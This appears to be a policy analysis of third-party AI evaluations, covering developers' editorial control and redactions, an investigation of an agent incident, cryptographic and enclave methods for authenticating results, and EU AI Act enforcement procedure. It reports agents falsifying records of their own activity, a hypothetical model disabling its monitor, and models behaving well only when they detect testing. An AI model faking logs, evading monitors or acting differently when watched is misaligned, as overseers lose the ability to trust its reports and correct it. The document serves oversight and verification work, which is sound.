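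Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter the same month. Reuters reports that the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Protection from retaliation would matter even to evaluators who control what they write, because they will want companies to invite them back.

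In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said both companies wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. But for new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learn how its models operate and the two sides establish a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information,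 and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

These replies do not refute the whole story. Anthropic openly claims the power to approve new firms' reports, an exception that Reuters does not mention in its account of Amodei's September promise. Anthropic had also named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but had not settled the reporting terms. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, Faculty will need Anthropic's consent to publish. If OpenAI's contracts now match its reply, the company has retreated from the written approval requirement in its 2025 excerpts.

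Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely put such clauses in their contracts with other firms. How much the clause restricts an evaluator depends on the definition of "confidential". A definition as broad as OpenAI's in 2025 could cover most of a report on an unreleased model.

The companies were still negotiating, so the terms were not final. In November, OpenAI signed its first agreements with embedded assessors. The same month, Amodei proposed principles for AI laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. A law could give evaluators a right to publish that no developer could negotiate away, whereas Anthropic can withdraw a voluntary step unless a contract also requires it.

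### How OpenAI and the investigators edited the Hugging Face report

The METR and Redwood investigation provides the most detailed public record of how a developer and outside researchers agree on the wording of a report. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI at the outset that they could broadly describe the scope and terms of their work, and that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

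The investigators submitted a first report on 1 August and expanded versions on 7 and 19 August. OpenAI gave feedback each time, with redactions in the second and third rounds. In response, the investigators corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They published on 26 August, at the same time as OpenAI published its own report. OpenAI's report drew on their findings, but they did not see it before publication.

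OpenAI redacted several kinds of material to protect its intellectual property:

- The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others.
- OpenAI removed some context on how it had trained and used the main model behind the attack.
- The size of the agents' budgets is missing, along with parts of several agents' names.
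- OpenAI withheld details of how often the agents' containers (the isolated environments they ran in) reset, and how the agents studied those resets.

The report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing "important to our conclusions" except where the text notes it. OpenAI and the investigators tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. The investigators included the statement so they could warn readers if OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe it. In some places they also say whether a redaction mattered. For example, they did not consider the details of the resets important to understanding the incident.

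Some cuts still limit what readers can check. One calculation suggested that resets had left 7.5% of the agents' activity out of the records, but the investigators thought this was too high and estimated around 3–4%. Their reasons are redacted. In one passage, an agent seemed unsure whether a trick for faking its own records would work. The passage was not among the 30 quotations, and the investigators did not understand it well enough to paraphrase it, so readers cannot judge it. Neither gap undermines the main findings, which rest on about 1,300 transcripts.

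The statement also covers only the investigators' own conclusions. Details of how OpenAI trained the model had little bearing on the seven agreed questions, but they could matter a great deal in judging whether later models will behave the same way.

METR depends on good relationships with developers, and the investigators worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They acknowledged in a footnote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but they stood by their substantive claims.

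Their worry was reasonable, because the public might have learned less overall if a harsher report had led the next company to investigate alone. But readers can't tell which judgement calls the worry affected or how much, and a redaction statement can't show what the writers chose not to write. Few evaluators admit to this pressure in print, though many probably feel it. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

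### The developers' case for control

Developers want a say over reports because evaluators see trade secrets. An embedded evaluator may learn how a company trains its models, and Anthropic and OpenAI are both seeking very high valuations that depend partly on that knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues explore cryptographic and hardware methods that could let an evaluator run a test without seeing all the information it relies on. These methods suit a fixed test better than an open-ended investigation, where people have to read documents and ask questions.

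The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a rival could learn from the agents' budgets in the Hugging Face attack how much computing power OpenAI spends on a test, while a safety researcher would want to know how long an agent could pursue an unwanted goal before its budget ran out. A range, such as "between two and five days", might be enough for the researcher without helping the rival much.

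Developers also argue that reports can contain dangerous detail, such as the command that switches off the logger. In an opinion piece in The Financial Express, a start-up investor and corporate adviser objects that protecting technical details is different from protecting a company from embarrassment. As with a jailbreak, the report can give the percentage and the verdict but omit the command, at least until the developer has fixed the problem.

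Companies also worry that evaluators' staff could take what they learn to a rival. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion in October included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The risk is real because few people are qualified and several companies want them. But controlling a report does not stop an evaluator from sharing what she remembers with a new employer. Confidentiality agreements and waiting periods before a move address that problem directly.

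The measures under discussion have drawbacks. An employee is less likely to mention an awkward fact to an evaluator when a colleague is watching. Banning evaluators from working at two companies at once would make it harder for them to compare the companies' practices, and an evaluator with only one client has more to lose by upsetting it.

If a developer can already redact sensitive details such as training methods from an evaluator's report, giving it final approval over the text would mainly add the power to block conclusions it dislikes. The best argument for approval is that publication is irreversible. If an evaluator publishes a training method by mistake, a correction can't undo the disclosure to rivals. But the developer can prevent that disclosure by redacting the method before publication.

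A careless new evaluator could do serious damage with a false accusation, which is presumably why Anthropic treats new firms differently. Outsiders can easily misread an unfamiliar system. The METR and Redwood investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Mistakes like this justify letting the developer correct facts and answer the report in public, but not letting it block a new evaluator's accurate finding, especially since new evaluators are likely to be the least able to resist.

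### Testing four remedies

A time-limited comment period would stop a developer from blocking a report by never replying. The contract could give the developer ten business days to send corrections, comments and proposed redactions, after which the evaluator may publish. OpenAI took one, five and one days to respond to the three drafts of the Hugging Face report, so ten business days should be enough even for a complicated case. An unfixed security flaw could justify delaying the dangerous details for longer, while the evaluator published the rest on time. Even with a deadline, the developer of the coding agent could still redact the 4.5% figure during the comment period.

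A published reply would be a better place for developers' comments. In the example, the evaluator would keep the word "inadequate", and the developer would write beside it that staff notice a missing log within an hour. An expert could then ask how often staff check. The developer could make its full case, and readers would know who made each claim.

The evaluator should see the developer's reply before publication and be able to correct factual errors in it. The METR and Redwood investigators could not do this with OpenAI's report, although OpenAI had read three drafts of theirs. A large company also reaches far more people than a small nonprofit, so a misleading reply could easily keep an accurate report from being noticed.

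Stating material redactions takes little effort, and evaluators already do it. For METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed in an online comment what the team had redacted: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context on an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that none of it affected the conclusions.

The statement works best if the contract guarantees the right to publish it and leaves the wording to the evaluator. It should describe what kind of material is missing, since a redaction may be irrelevant to the evaluator's question but crucial to a reader's. A reader of the invented report would know to ask for the failure rate if the statement read "The developer removed the failure rate," but not if it read "The developer made redactions for confidentiality."

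An independent reviewer could settle disputes that the other remedies only expose. The Financial Express piece proposes that someone with security expertise decide what to withhold from the public version where disclosure could enable harm. The report would still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any material disagreement. In the example, the reviewer would probably let the developer withhold the command, but would ask what a rival or attacker could do with the figure of 4.5%. If the developer had no good answer, the reviewer would restore the figure. The party that wants secrecy would therefore have to justify it, which would fit the AAIMES Network's advice that evaluators should maximise transparency by default.

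Having a reviewer check redactions adds delay and cost, and lets one more person see the redacted information. Many of the people with enough expertise have also worked for developers or hope to. Limiting the reviewer to disputed redactions would keep the workload small, and a government testing institute could do the job if it had the staff. But an institute that relies on developers' goodwill for its own access would face some of the same pressure as the evaluator.

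A good contract would combine a deadline, a published reply and a redaction statement, and send only the remaining disputes to a reviewer. Even then, an evaluator could soften its report in order to be invited back. Guaranteeing access for several years or letting someone other than the developer choose the evaluator would reduce that pressure. Without one of these, the protection from retaliation demanded in the letter will be hard to provide, because a developer never has to explain why it did not renew a contract.

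### How companies respond to published findings

Freedom to publish matters more if developers act on what evaluators find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center study by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, looked for public evidence that developers do. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

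The researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings in these reports. They classified 211 as adverse, meaning that the finding was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own public frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

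The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They documented some policy uptake by governments for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of serious warnings that the study counted as having no response. A developer may fix a weakness quietly, either to avoid drawing attackers to it or because several teams had already reported it. The study would count such a fix as no response unless the company credited the finding. Its figures therefore measure how often outsiders can confirm a response, and developers probably fixed a larger share of the problems.

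The sample also consists only of published reports, so it excludes any finding that a developer blocked or an evaluator left out. The study therefore cannot show how developers treat the findings they most want to keep private. They might fix those faster because the risk is serious, or more slowly because nobody outside is watching.

Casper and his co-authors compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. A contract could provide a small part of this by requiring the developer to state in its published reply what it changed, or why it changed nothing. The evaluator could retest the model six months later. In the logger example, a second set of 200 runs could show whether the failure rate had fallen from 4.5%,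 but the first set had only nine failures, so a modest improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance.

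## How a result is shown to be authentic

Retesting a model after six months, as in the logger example, is useful only if both sets of records are genuine. A regulator who receives a file reporting 9 failures in 200 runs has four questions to settle before relying on it:

- Who sent the document? A report under the evaluator's name could come from a competitor who copied its layout.
- Has anyone altered it? Someone at the developer could have changed the 9 to a 2 before forwarding it.
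- Which checkpoint did the evaluator test? The developer could have supplied a more cautious version than the one it plans to release.
- Does the transcript record what happened? The log could omit a command the agent ran, or include one it never ran.

Each question needs its own evidence. A correctly signed report can still describe the wrong checkpoint.

### A genuine record of a poor test

Authenticity is separate from validity, which is whether a test measures what the reader cares about. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to prove a model's score mathematically, but warns that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

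A developer can also choose which authentic scores to publish. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study in which a leading developer tested 27 private variants of its models on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. All 27 scores could have been genuine, but the best of 27 noisy scores is partly due to luck.

A perfect transcript can also record good behaviour that a model shows only because it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that this could undermine evaluation evidence.

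### The EU's rule on signatures

The European Commission normally exchanges documents digitally in its model evaluations and fine proceedings. Article 14(2) of Regulation 2026/1755 requires at least one qualified electronic signature on them, the strictest kind in EU law. An approved provider checks the signer's identity beforehand, and the signature stops verifying if anyone changes the document after it is signed.

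This signature identifies a person, but the Commission also needs to know whether that person may act for the company. Article 7(6) therefore requires written proof of authority from anyone who submits a developer's response to preliminary findings. Without it, a disgruntled engineer with a valid signature could file a response in the company's name that management had never seen.

Under Article 14(5), a file counts as not received if it is unusable or infected, or if its signature cannot be verified. One unusable part is enough for the whole file to count as not received, so a developer with 200 transcripts should probably send them as separate files. Article 14(5) does not mention unsigned documents, though these would clearly breach Article 14(2).

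Article 14(6) gives the sender a chance to comment and fix the defect, so a developer whose signature fails for a technical reason can sign again. The regulation doesn't specify whether the corrected file keeps its original date, which could matter for a response sent on the last day.

These rules help the Commission establish who sent a file and whether anyone changed it after signing. They don't establish which checkpoint the developer tested or whether the transcript is true. For example, if an engineer deletes ten embarrassing runs from a log and a company lawyer who doesn't know this then signs the file, the signature is valid even though the log is false.

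Article 7(3) requires the developer's response to be correct, complete and not misleading. This requirement gives the developer a reason to be honest, but the Commission still needs a way to find out if the response leaves out ten evaluation runs.

### Hashes and digital signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short string, often 64 characters long, that a standard program computes from a file. Anyone with the same file gets the same string. Changing a single character produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can publish the hash of its model's weights without revealing the weights. If a regulator later obtains the weights, it can compute their hash and check whether it matches the published one.

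A digital signature ties a file to a signer. The evaluator signs the file's hash with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Hashing and signing take very little compute, even for very large models.

The two Mythos Preview checkpoints would have had different hashes despite sharing a name. But routine conversions also change the hash, such as quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose that secure hardware do the conversion and sign a statement linking the old hash to the new one. Readers would then know where the smaller model came from, but not whether it behaves the same way.

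A hash identifies a file without showing that anyone ran it. A developer could publish the hash of one checkpoint and test another.

### Attestation by secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The manufacturer builds a secret into the chip, from which the chip derives a key. It uses this key to sign a hash of the software running in the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues use such signed statements, called attestations, in a test with five steps:

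1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. The enclave starts and signs a hash of its own software. The developer and the auditor compare this with the version they expect.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. Neither can read the other's files.
4. The enclave hashes both, runs the test and computes a score.
5. The enclave signs a statement that links the hashes to the score and publishes it in a public register.

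Their prototype tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits. The enclave technology did not support GPUs, the chips that normally run such models, so the test ran at only 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on a GPU without an enclave. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline ratio of 21.7 matches the figure for the ordinary processor without an enclave. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the quantized model scored 51.4% and the full-precision version 58.9%, so an authentic score for one could mislead readers about the other.

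Newer hardware adds much less overhead, which Trask and colleagues put below 5% for a GPU enclave. They report what they believe is the first enclave test of one organisation's frontier-class proprietary model on another's private questions. The test ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single Nvidia H100 GPU, with questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had processed before. A 2024 trial with AISI and Anthropic had used five rows of test data and GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

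The largest models need many GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that enclaves did not support running a model across several GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's newer hardware encrypts the links between GPUs and lets a remote user verify the whole setup. Trask and colleagues still list tests across many machines as future work.

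The pilot would not have satisfied a regulator that suspected Google of cheating. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, and outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude, but here the cloud company was also the developer under test. AVERI, the auditing institute involved, knew about the uninspected code and accepted the set-up, which seems reasonable for a pilot. For a contested result, a regulator should insist that the enclave run on a cloud not owned by the developer.

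Everyone must also trust the chip maker, and researchers have broken enclaves before. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several makers' chips. This makes a result harder to fake but the weights easier to steal, because a thief has to break only one of the enclaves.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince others that a model whose weights have a certain hash gives a certain output for a certain input, without revealing the weights. This requires no trust in a chip maker.

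South and colleagues first turn the model into a long list of arithmetic constraints and generate two keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them. The developer runs the model normally on the test questions, then computes a proof for each answer and bundles the proofs so that anyone can check the answers and recalculate the score. The developer can hide individual answers and prove only the overall score, but readers then can't look for problems that aren't visible in the overall score, such as much worse results for one group of people.

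The method was extremely slow in 2024, but later systems handle far larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM. *Maverick* (2026) gives timings for Anthropic's FlashProve. In *Sable* (2026), Solberg describes FlashProve's limits and presents his own system.

| System | Model | Time and cost | Important limit |
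|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds to prove one inference, with a 219 GB key | Needs a separate proof for every token |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388.3 seconds to prove an inference | Approximates some of the model's operations |
| FlashProve | Llama 4, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt; about 21 seconds to check | Does not check the random choices a model makes between possible next tokens |
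| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents to prove 4,096 tokens; 19 seconds to check | Not zero-knowledge; about 20,000 proofs would leak closed weights |

Sable therefore suits open models, whose weights are already public. It also proves the output of a modified version of the model. Models normally compute with rounded decimals, and the results can vary with the hardware and the order of the sums, so Solberg substitutes a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard text, the token this version ranked most likely to come next matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. A regulator could rely on the proof only for the whole-number version, so the developer would have to test and serve that version.

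Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) claims to avoid such changes to the service. But proving an output took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the argument that the method keeps secrets is not yet complete.

Long agent tests are a bigger obstacle. AISI's cyber tests allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. At Sable's price and speed for 4,096 tokens, proving an attempt of that length would cost about $780 and occupy a GPU for 13 days. The real cost would be higher, because proofs get more expensive as the context grows and leading models are probably much larger.

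A proof also covers only the model's side of the exchange. It can show that the model wrote a command after reading a certain message, but not that the message came from a real server rather than being typed by someone at the developer.

Checking only a sample of the computation takes much less computation than checking all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the developer commits to a record of the whole computation and then reveals a few randomly chosen paths through it. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12.44 milliseconds. A developer that cheats may pass one check but will probably fail a later one if the checks continue.

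### Repeating the test

An independent evaluator can also rerun the test on the same checkpoint. Suppose a developer reports that a model solved 24 of 200 hacking tasks (12%). If the evaluator gets 31, the results are consistent, because differences of this size often arise by chance. If the evaluator gets 70, chance is an unlikely explanation. The developer may have forged the result, or the evaluator may have used better tools or a larger token budget. In either case, the developer should have to explain the gap.

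Evaluators should compare success rates and not expect identical transcripts. One changed token can alter everything the model writes afterwards, so two genuine runs may look quite different.

Repeating a test costs about as much as running the original and is sometimes impossible. McCaslin and colleagues note that even a very detailed report may not be enough to repeat a test, because the developer may have used private versions of the model, tools or questions. The model may also be unavailable, as METR and Redwood found at OpenAI. Rare events are particularly hard to confirm because an honest second test may miss them.

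### A worked example

Suppose the developer of Alder, the invented model from the earlier timeline, wants to prove to the AI Office that the result of 24 in 200 is authentic.

Before the test, the developer adds a long random string to the file of 200 tasks, so that nobody can use the file's hash to confirm a guess about its contents. It then hashes the file and the model's weights, signs both hashes, and sends them to the AI Office. If the developer later switches checkpoints or removes difficult tasks, the hashes won't match.

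An outside evaluator then supervises the test on the developer's servers. It hashes the weights itself, loads those same weights and watches the run. When the test ends, the developer hashes the log and gives the evaluator that hash before anyone leaves the room. The evaluator signs a short statement with the three hashes, the settings and the score.

The developer sends the statement, the tasks and the log to the AI Office under a qualified signature. Staff there verify the signatures, recompute the hashes of the tasks and log, and count the solved tasks. If they doubt the hash of the weights, the Commission can demand access to the weights and recompute the hash.

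| Point | What the AI Office learns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | An identified person sent the file, and someone with the evaluator's key signed the statement | Whether someone stole the key |
| Alteration | The tasks and log match the hashes in the evaluator's statement | Whether anyone changed the log before the developer hashed it |
| Checkpoint | The evaluator vouches that it loaded the weights with the stated hash | Whether the developer's servers secretly ran other weights; an enclave would make this much harder |
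| Transcript | The log contains 24 solved tasks | Whether the log matches what happened |
| Other runs | The developer committed to this run in advance | Whether it had already run the test five times and discarded worse results |
| Validity | The tasks and settings, which experts can judge | Whether Alder recognised the test, or could do better with more effort |
| Public service | Nothing | Whether customers get the same weights |

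The log is the weakest part of this evidence. Investigators of a 2026 incident found that agents under test had falsified records of their own activity. A log must therefore come from a source that the tested system cannot write to. In the Alder test, a separate computer could record every message between Alder and its tools, using an account that Alder cannot access. The evaluator should control that computer, because the developer also has reasons to edit the log.

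Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help, because an instance would halt if a model tried to change its weights or test environment. The Blackwell paper describes attestation as a measurement of the software loaded at launch, which would not by itself reveal a later change, so the enclave would also have to block changes or keep measuring during the run.

### Whether customers get the tested model

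Song points out that customers who use a closed model over the internet cannot normally check which model, precision, hidden prompt or reasoning budget the company used. The company may have a reason to substitute a weaker model, which is often cheaper to run.

Schnabl and colleagues would run the public service in an enclave too. The enclave would load only weights whose hash matched that of the audited weights, and it would sign a statement with each reply. South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge individual answers, so that the company has to prove only those. If a company used a cheaper model for 5% of requests, 60 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of catching it.

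Some of this technology is already on sale. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service with a public list of approved model, software and system prompt versions. It adds that Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented such a service, and that none of the four vendors examined offered Nvidia's GPU attestation through their APIs. It argues that companies could comply with a legal requirement for attested inference within two to three years by adapting existing infrastructure.

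Even with the right weights, a model may not behave as it did when tested, because the company can change the system prompt or switch off a filter. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings to lapse when those conditions change. In its statement on Alder, the evaluator could name the filter version and system prompt as well as the weights, so that readers would know when the statement had expired.

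### How much weight an unauthenticated result deserves

An outsider often cannot prove which checkpoint it tested, because the developer usually controls the weights. If results that nobody can authenticate were always rejected, a developer could suppress a damaging one by refusing to confirm the checkpoint's hash. There are still good reasons to reject such results. A language model can write a convincing fake transcript in seconds, and a developer should not have to disprove every anonymous file. A strict rule would also encourage evaluators to sign and hash their records.

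The regulator should therefore consider what is missing and who could supply it. If a signature fails, the regulator should allow the defect to be corrected, as Article 14(6) provides. If a developer relies on a favourable result but refuses to identify the checkpoint when asked, the regulator should give the result no weight, since the developer could easily have answered.

An unsigned result from an outsider or an anonymous employee is most useful as a lead. The employee may be unable to sign anonymously, because a qualified signature identifies the signer. Suppose the AI Office receives an unsigned transcript in which Alder disables a monitor after a particular error message. Staff don't have to decide whether the transcript is genuine, because the Commission can demand access to Alder, reproduce the error 200 times and keep its own record. If Alder disables the monitor in 14 of those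 runs, the Commission can rely on them.

If the behaviour shown in a transcript does not appear in 200 test runs, the transcript may be fake, but it may also come from another checkpoint or show a rare event. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has a 13% chance of never appearing in 200. The AI Office should ask which checkpoints existed on the date of the transcript and test those before closing the matter.

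Courts have their own rules on authentication. A regulator can accept weaker evidence when it is only deciding what to test next, but it should be more careful when deciding whether to restrict a model. Under Article 5(3), urgent interim measures require a prima facie finding that the developer broke the law, and an unsigned transcript would be weak evidence for that finding. If the transcript describes an immediate danger, the Commission could set a very short deadline for access to the model and run the test before deciding whether to impose measures.

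## A developer's right to answer a regulator's findings

If the Commission's own tests confirm that Alder disables its monitor, the Commission must hear the developer before fining it. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person, including companies, the right to be heard before an EU body takes a measure that would harm them. Article 101(2) of the AI Act requires the Commission to send the developer its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to respond before imposing a fine.

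Article 41 also gives people access to their file, subject to confidentiality and business secrecy. The right to a hearing would be of little use without this access, because a developer cannot rebut a document it has not seen. If the regulator cites only "testing that revealed weak safeguards", the developer can do little more than deny it, but if its experts can read the test, they may notice that the tester used an old checkpoint or that the grading program counted refusals as successes.

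### Precedents from competition law

The EU courts worked out most of the law on access to the file in competition cases, where the Commission also both investigates and fines companies. The courts have not yet ruled on the AI Act's procedure, but the competition rulings are probably the best guide because they protect the same basic right.

In *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1979), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not use a document against a company if keeping it secret prevents the company from responding effectively. In *Solvay* (1995), the Commission had withheld documents from ICI, a rival chemical company. The court annulled the decision against Solvay and held that the Commission cannot decide alone which documents are useful to the defence.

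*Aalborg Portland* (2004), a case about a cement cartel, explains what happens when the Commission wrongly withholds a document. If the document counts against the company, the court disregards it and asks whether the Commission would have reached the same result without it. If the document would have helped the company, it only has to show that it could have used the document in its defence. Suppose the Commission fines a developer after wrongly withholding two tests of Alder, one bad and one good. The fine could stand without the bad test if enough other evidence supports it. Withholding the good test is riskier for the Commission, because the developer doesn't have to prove that the test would have changed the outcome.

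### From evaluation to court

The European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, sets the rules for AI cases, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). A case against Alder's developer would probably start with an evaluation. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

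The Commission can then open proceedings. It may already have most of its evidence by then, because it can demand documents and test the model without opening proceedings. Under Article 8(1), the developer gets access to the file only after the Commission notifies it of the preliminary findings, and only if it asks. The developer may have as little as 21 days to respond, so it has good reason to ask the same day.

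The developer responds in writing, with at most 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or roughly 40,000 words. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they are "purely evidential and instrumental" and proportionate in number and length. The developer could therefore attach 200 transcripts, but an annex arguing about what they mean might count towards the limit.

The law firm CMS described the defence rights as "tightly structured" in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), its note on the March draft. Fifty pages is a reasonable limit for most cases. The lack of an oral hearing could be a bigger problem. In competition cases, companies can ask for one, and an independent hearing officer settles disputes about access to the file. Regulation 2026/1755 provides for neither. The Commission therefore investigates the developer, controls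 its access to the file and decides whether to fine it.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a decision against the developer, it closes the proceedings. If it imposes a fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the developer made under a code of practice. The developer can then go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, where company cases normally start in the General Court. Under Article 101(5), the court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine, so it can set its own figure, including one higher than the Commission's.

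### Measures before the formal hearing

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement, the Commission can order interim measures under Article 5(3) of the regulation, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. The regulation doesn't mention a hearing for these measures.

A developer probably has a right to be heard under a different law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which governs product safety checks. Article 94 of the AI Act extends the procedural rights in Article 18 of that regulation to providers of general-purpose models. Article 18 normally gives a company at least ten working days to be heard before an authority acts. In urgent cases, the authority can act first, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. Interim measures are urgent by definition, so a developer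 will probably be heard after they are imposed.

Suppose the Commission orders Alder off the market because of a test by an outside expert, before it has issued preliminary findings. The Commission must state the "exact grounds" for the order and tell Alder's developer what remedies it has. But the developer can't yet use Article 8 to see the test, so it would have to respond to a description of the evidence. Its lawyers could argue that the Charter, which outranks the regulation, entitles it to the test anyway, and they could ask the EU courts to suspend the order. The Commission could avoid much of the dispute by sending the developer the test with any secrets redacted.

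The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93 of the AI Act without treating the matter as urgent. Article 18 would then give the developer at least ten working days to respond, a week less than it would have for a proposed fine, even though losing the EU market could cost it much more. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue before it asks for such a measure, and this may be the developer's best chance to change the outcome. If the developer offers adequate safeguards during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter.

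Developers may also want a hearing before they let the Commission's testers in. In the Commission's March consultation on the draft, the Dutch business association AI & Partners objected that developers could not contest the terms of access before complying (PPC Land, 2026). The final regulation did not add a way to do so. However, Article 18 covers "any measure, decision or order", so a developer could argue that it deserves ten working days before an access decision too. The Commission would probably reply that advance notice gives a dishonest developer time to hide problems.

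### What is in the file, and who sees it

Under Article 8(2), the developer itself receives every document that the preliminary findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted. Article 8(3) normally gives its outside advisers the whole file without redactions, including documents the Commission chose not to cite. Those uncited documents often contain the evidence that helps the developer, since the Commission has little reason to cite a test that the model passed.

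Under this arrangement, called restricted disclosure, the developer names a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, none of whom may be its employees. They may not share the documents or their contents with anyone who has not signed the Commission's terms, including the developer. The Commission can require them to read some or all of the documents at its offices. If an adviser takes a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, the adviser and the developer must promptly tell the Commission. The adviser must also confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. The regulation does not ban the move, although the adviser may still remember what they read.

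In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold or redact a document even from the advisers, if the likely harm to whoever submitted it outweighs its importance to the defence. It can also give them redacted documents instead of unredacted ones to avoid "a disproportionate delay or administrative burden". This second power could matter more in practice, because AI cases may involve millions of pages of transcripts and almost any large file is a burden.

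Developers have no right of access to internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel or national authorities, because officials need to be able to disagree in writing without their emails becoming evidence. But Article 8(5) also lets the Commission disclose and use any information it needs to prove an infringement, so it could use an internal document against a developer that had no right to see it.

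It is unclear how far this exclusion covers the AI Office's own tests. Suppose the AI Office tests Alder in five set-ups and cites only the one where Alder's safeguards failed. The developer must receive the cited test, but the Commission might claim that the other four are internal working papers. The Commission would then be reporting selectively, which the rules try to prevent developers from doing. *Solvay* suggests a court would be unsympathetic to that claim.

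In *UPS* (2019), the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of a Commission decision that had blocked UPS's takeover of a rival delivery company. It did so because the Commission had relied partly on an economic model, changed the model late in the case, and not shown UPS the final version. By the same reasoning, the Commission should show a developer the final version of any grading program it relies on.

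The Commission also has to record what people tell it. In *Qualcomm* (2022), the General Court annulled a fine of about €997 million, partly because the Commission had not kept proper notes of calls and meetings with third parties. If an AI Office official phones an evaluator to ask whether a jailbreak works, the official should therefore write down the answer and add it to the case file.

### How the Commission decides what is secret

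Confidentiality claims usually come from whoever supplied the document. Under Article 9, the Commission can require the supplier to justify the claim for each document or part of a document, provide a redacted version and briefly describe each redaction. If the supplier doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. Anyone who voluntarily supplied a document has agreed that the Commission may show it to the developer or its advisers under Article 8.

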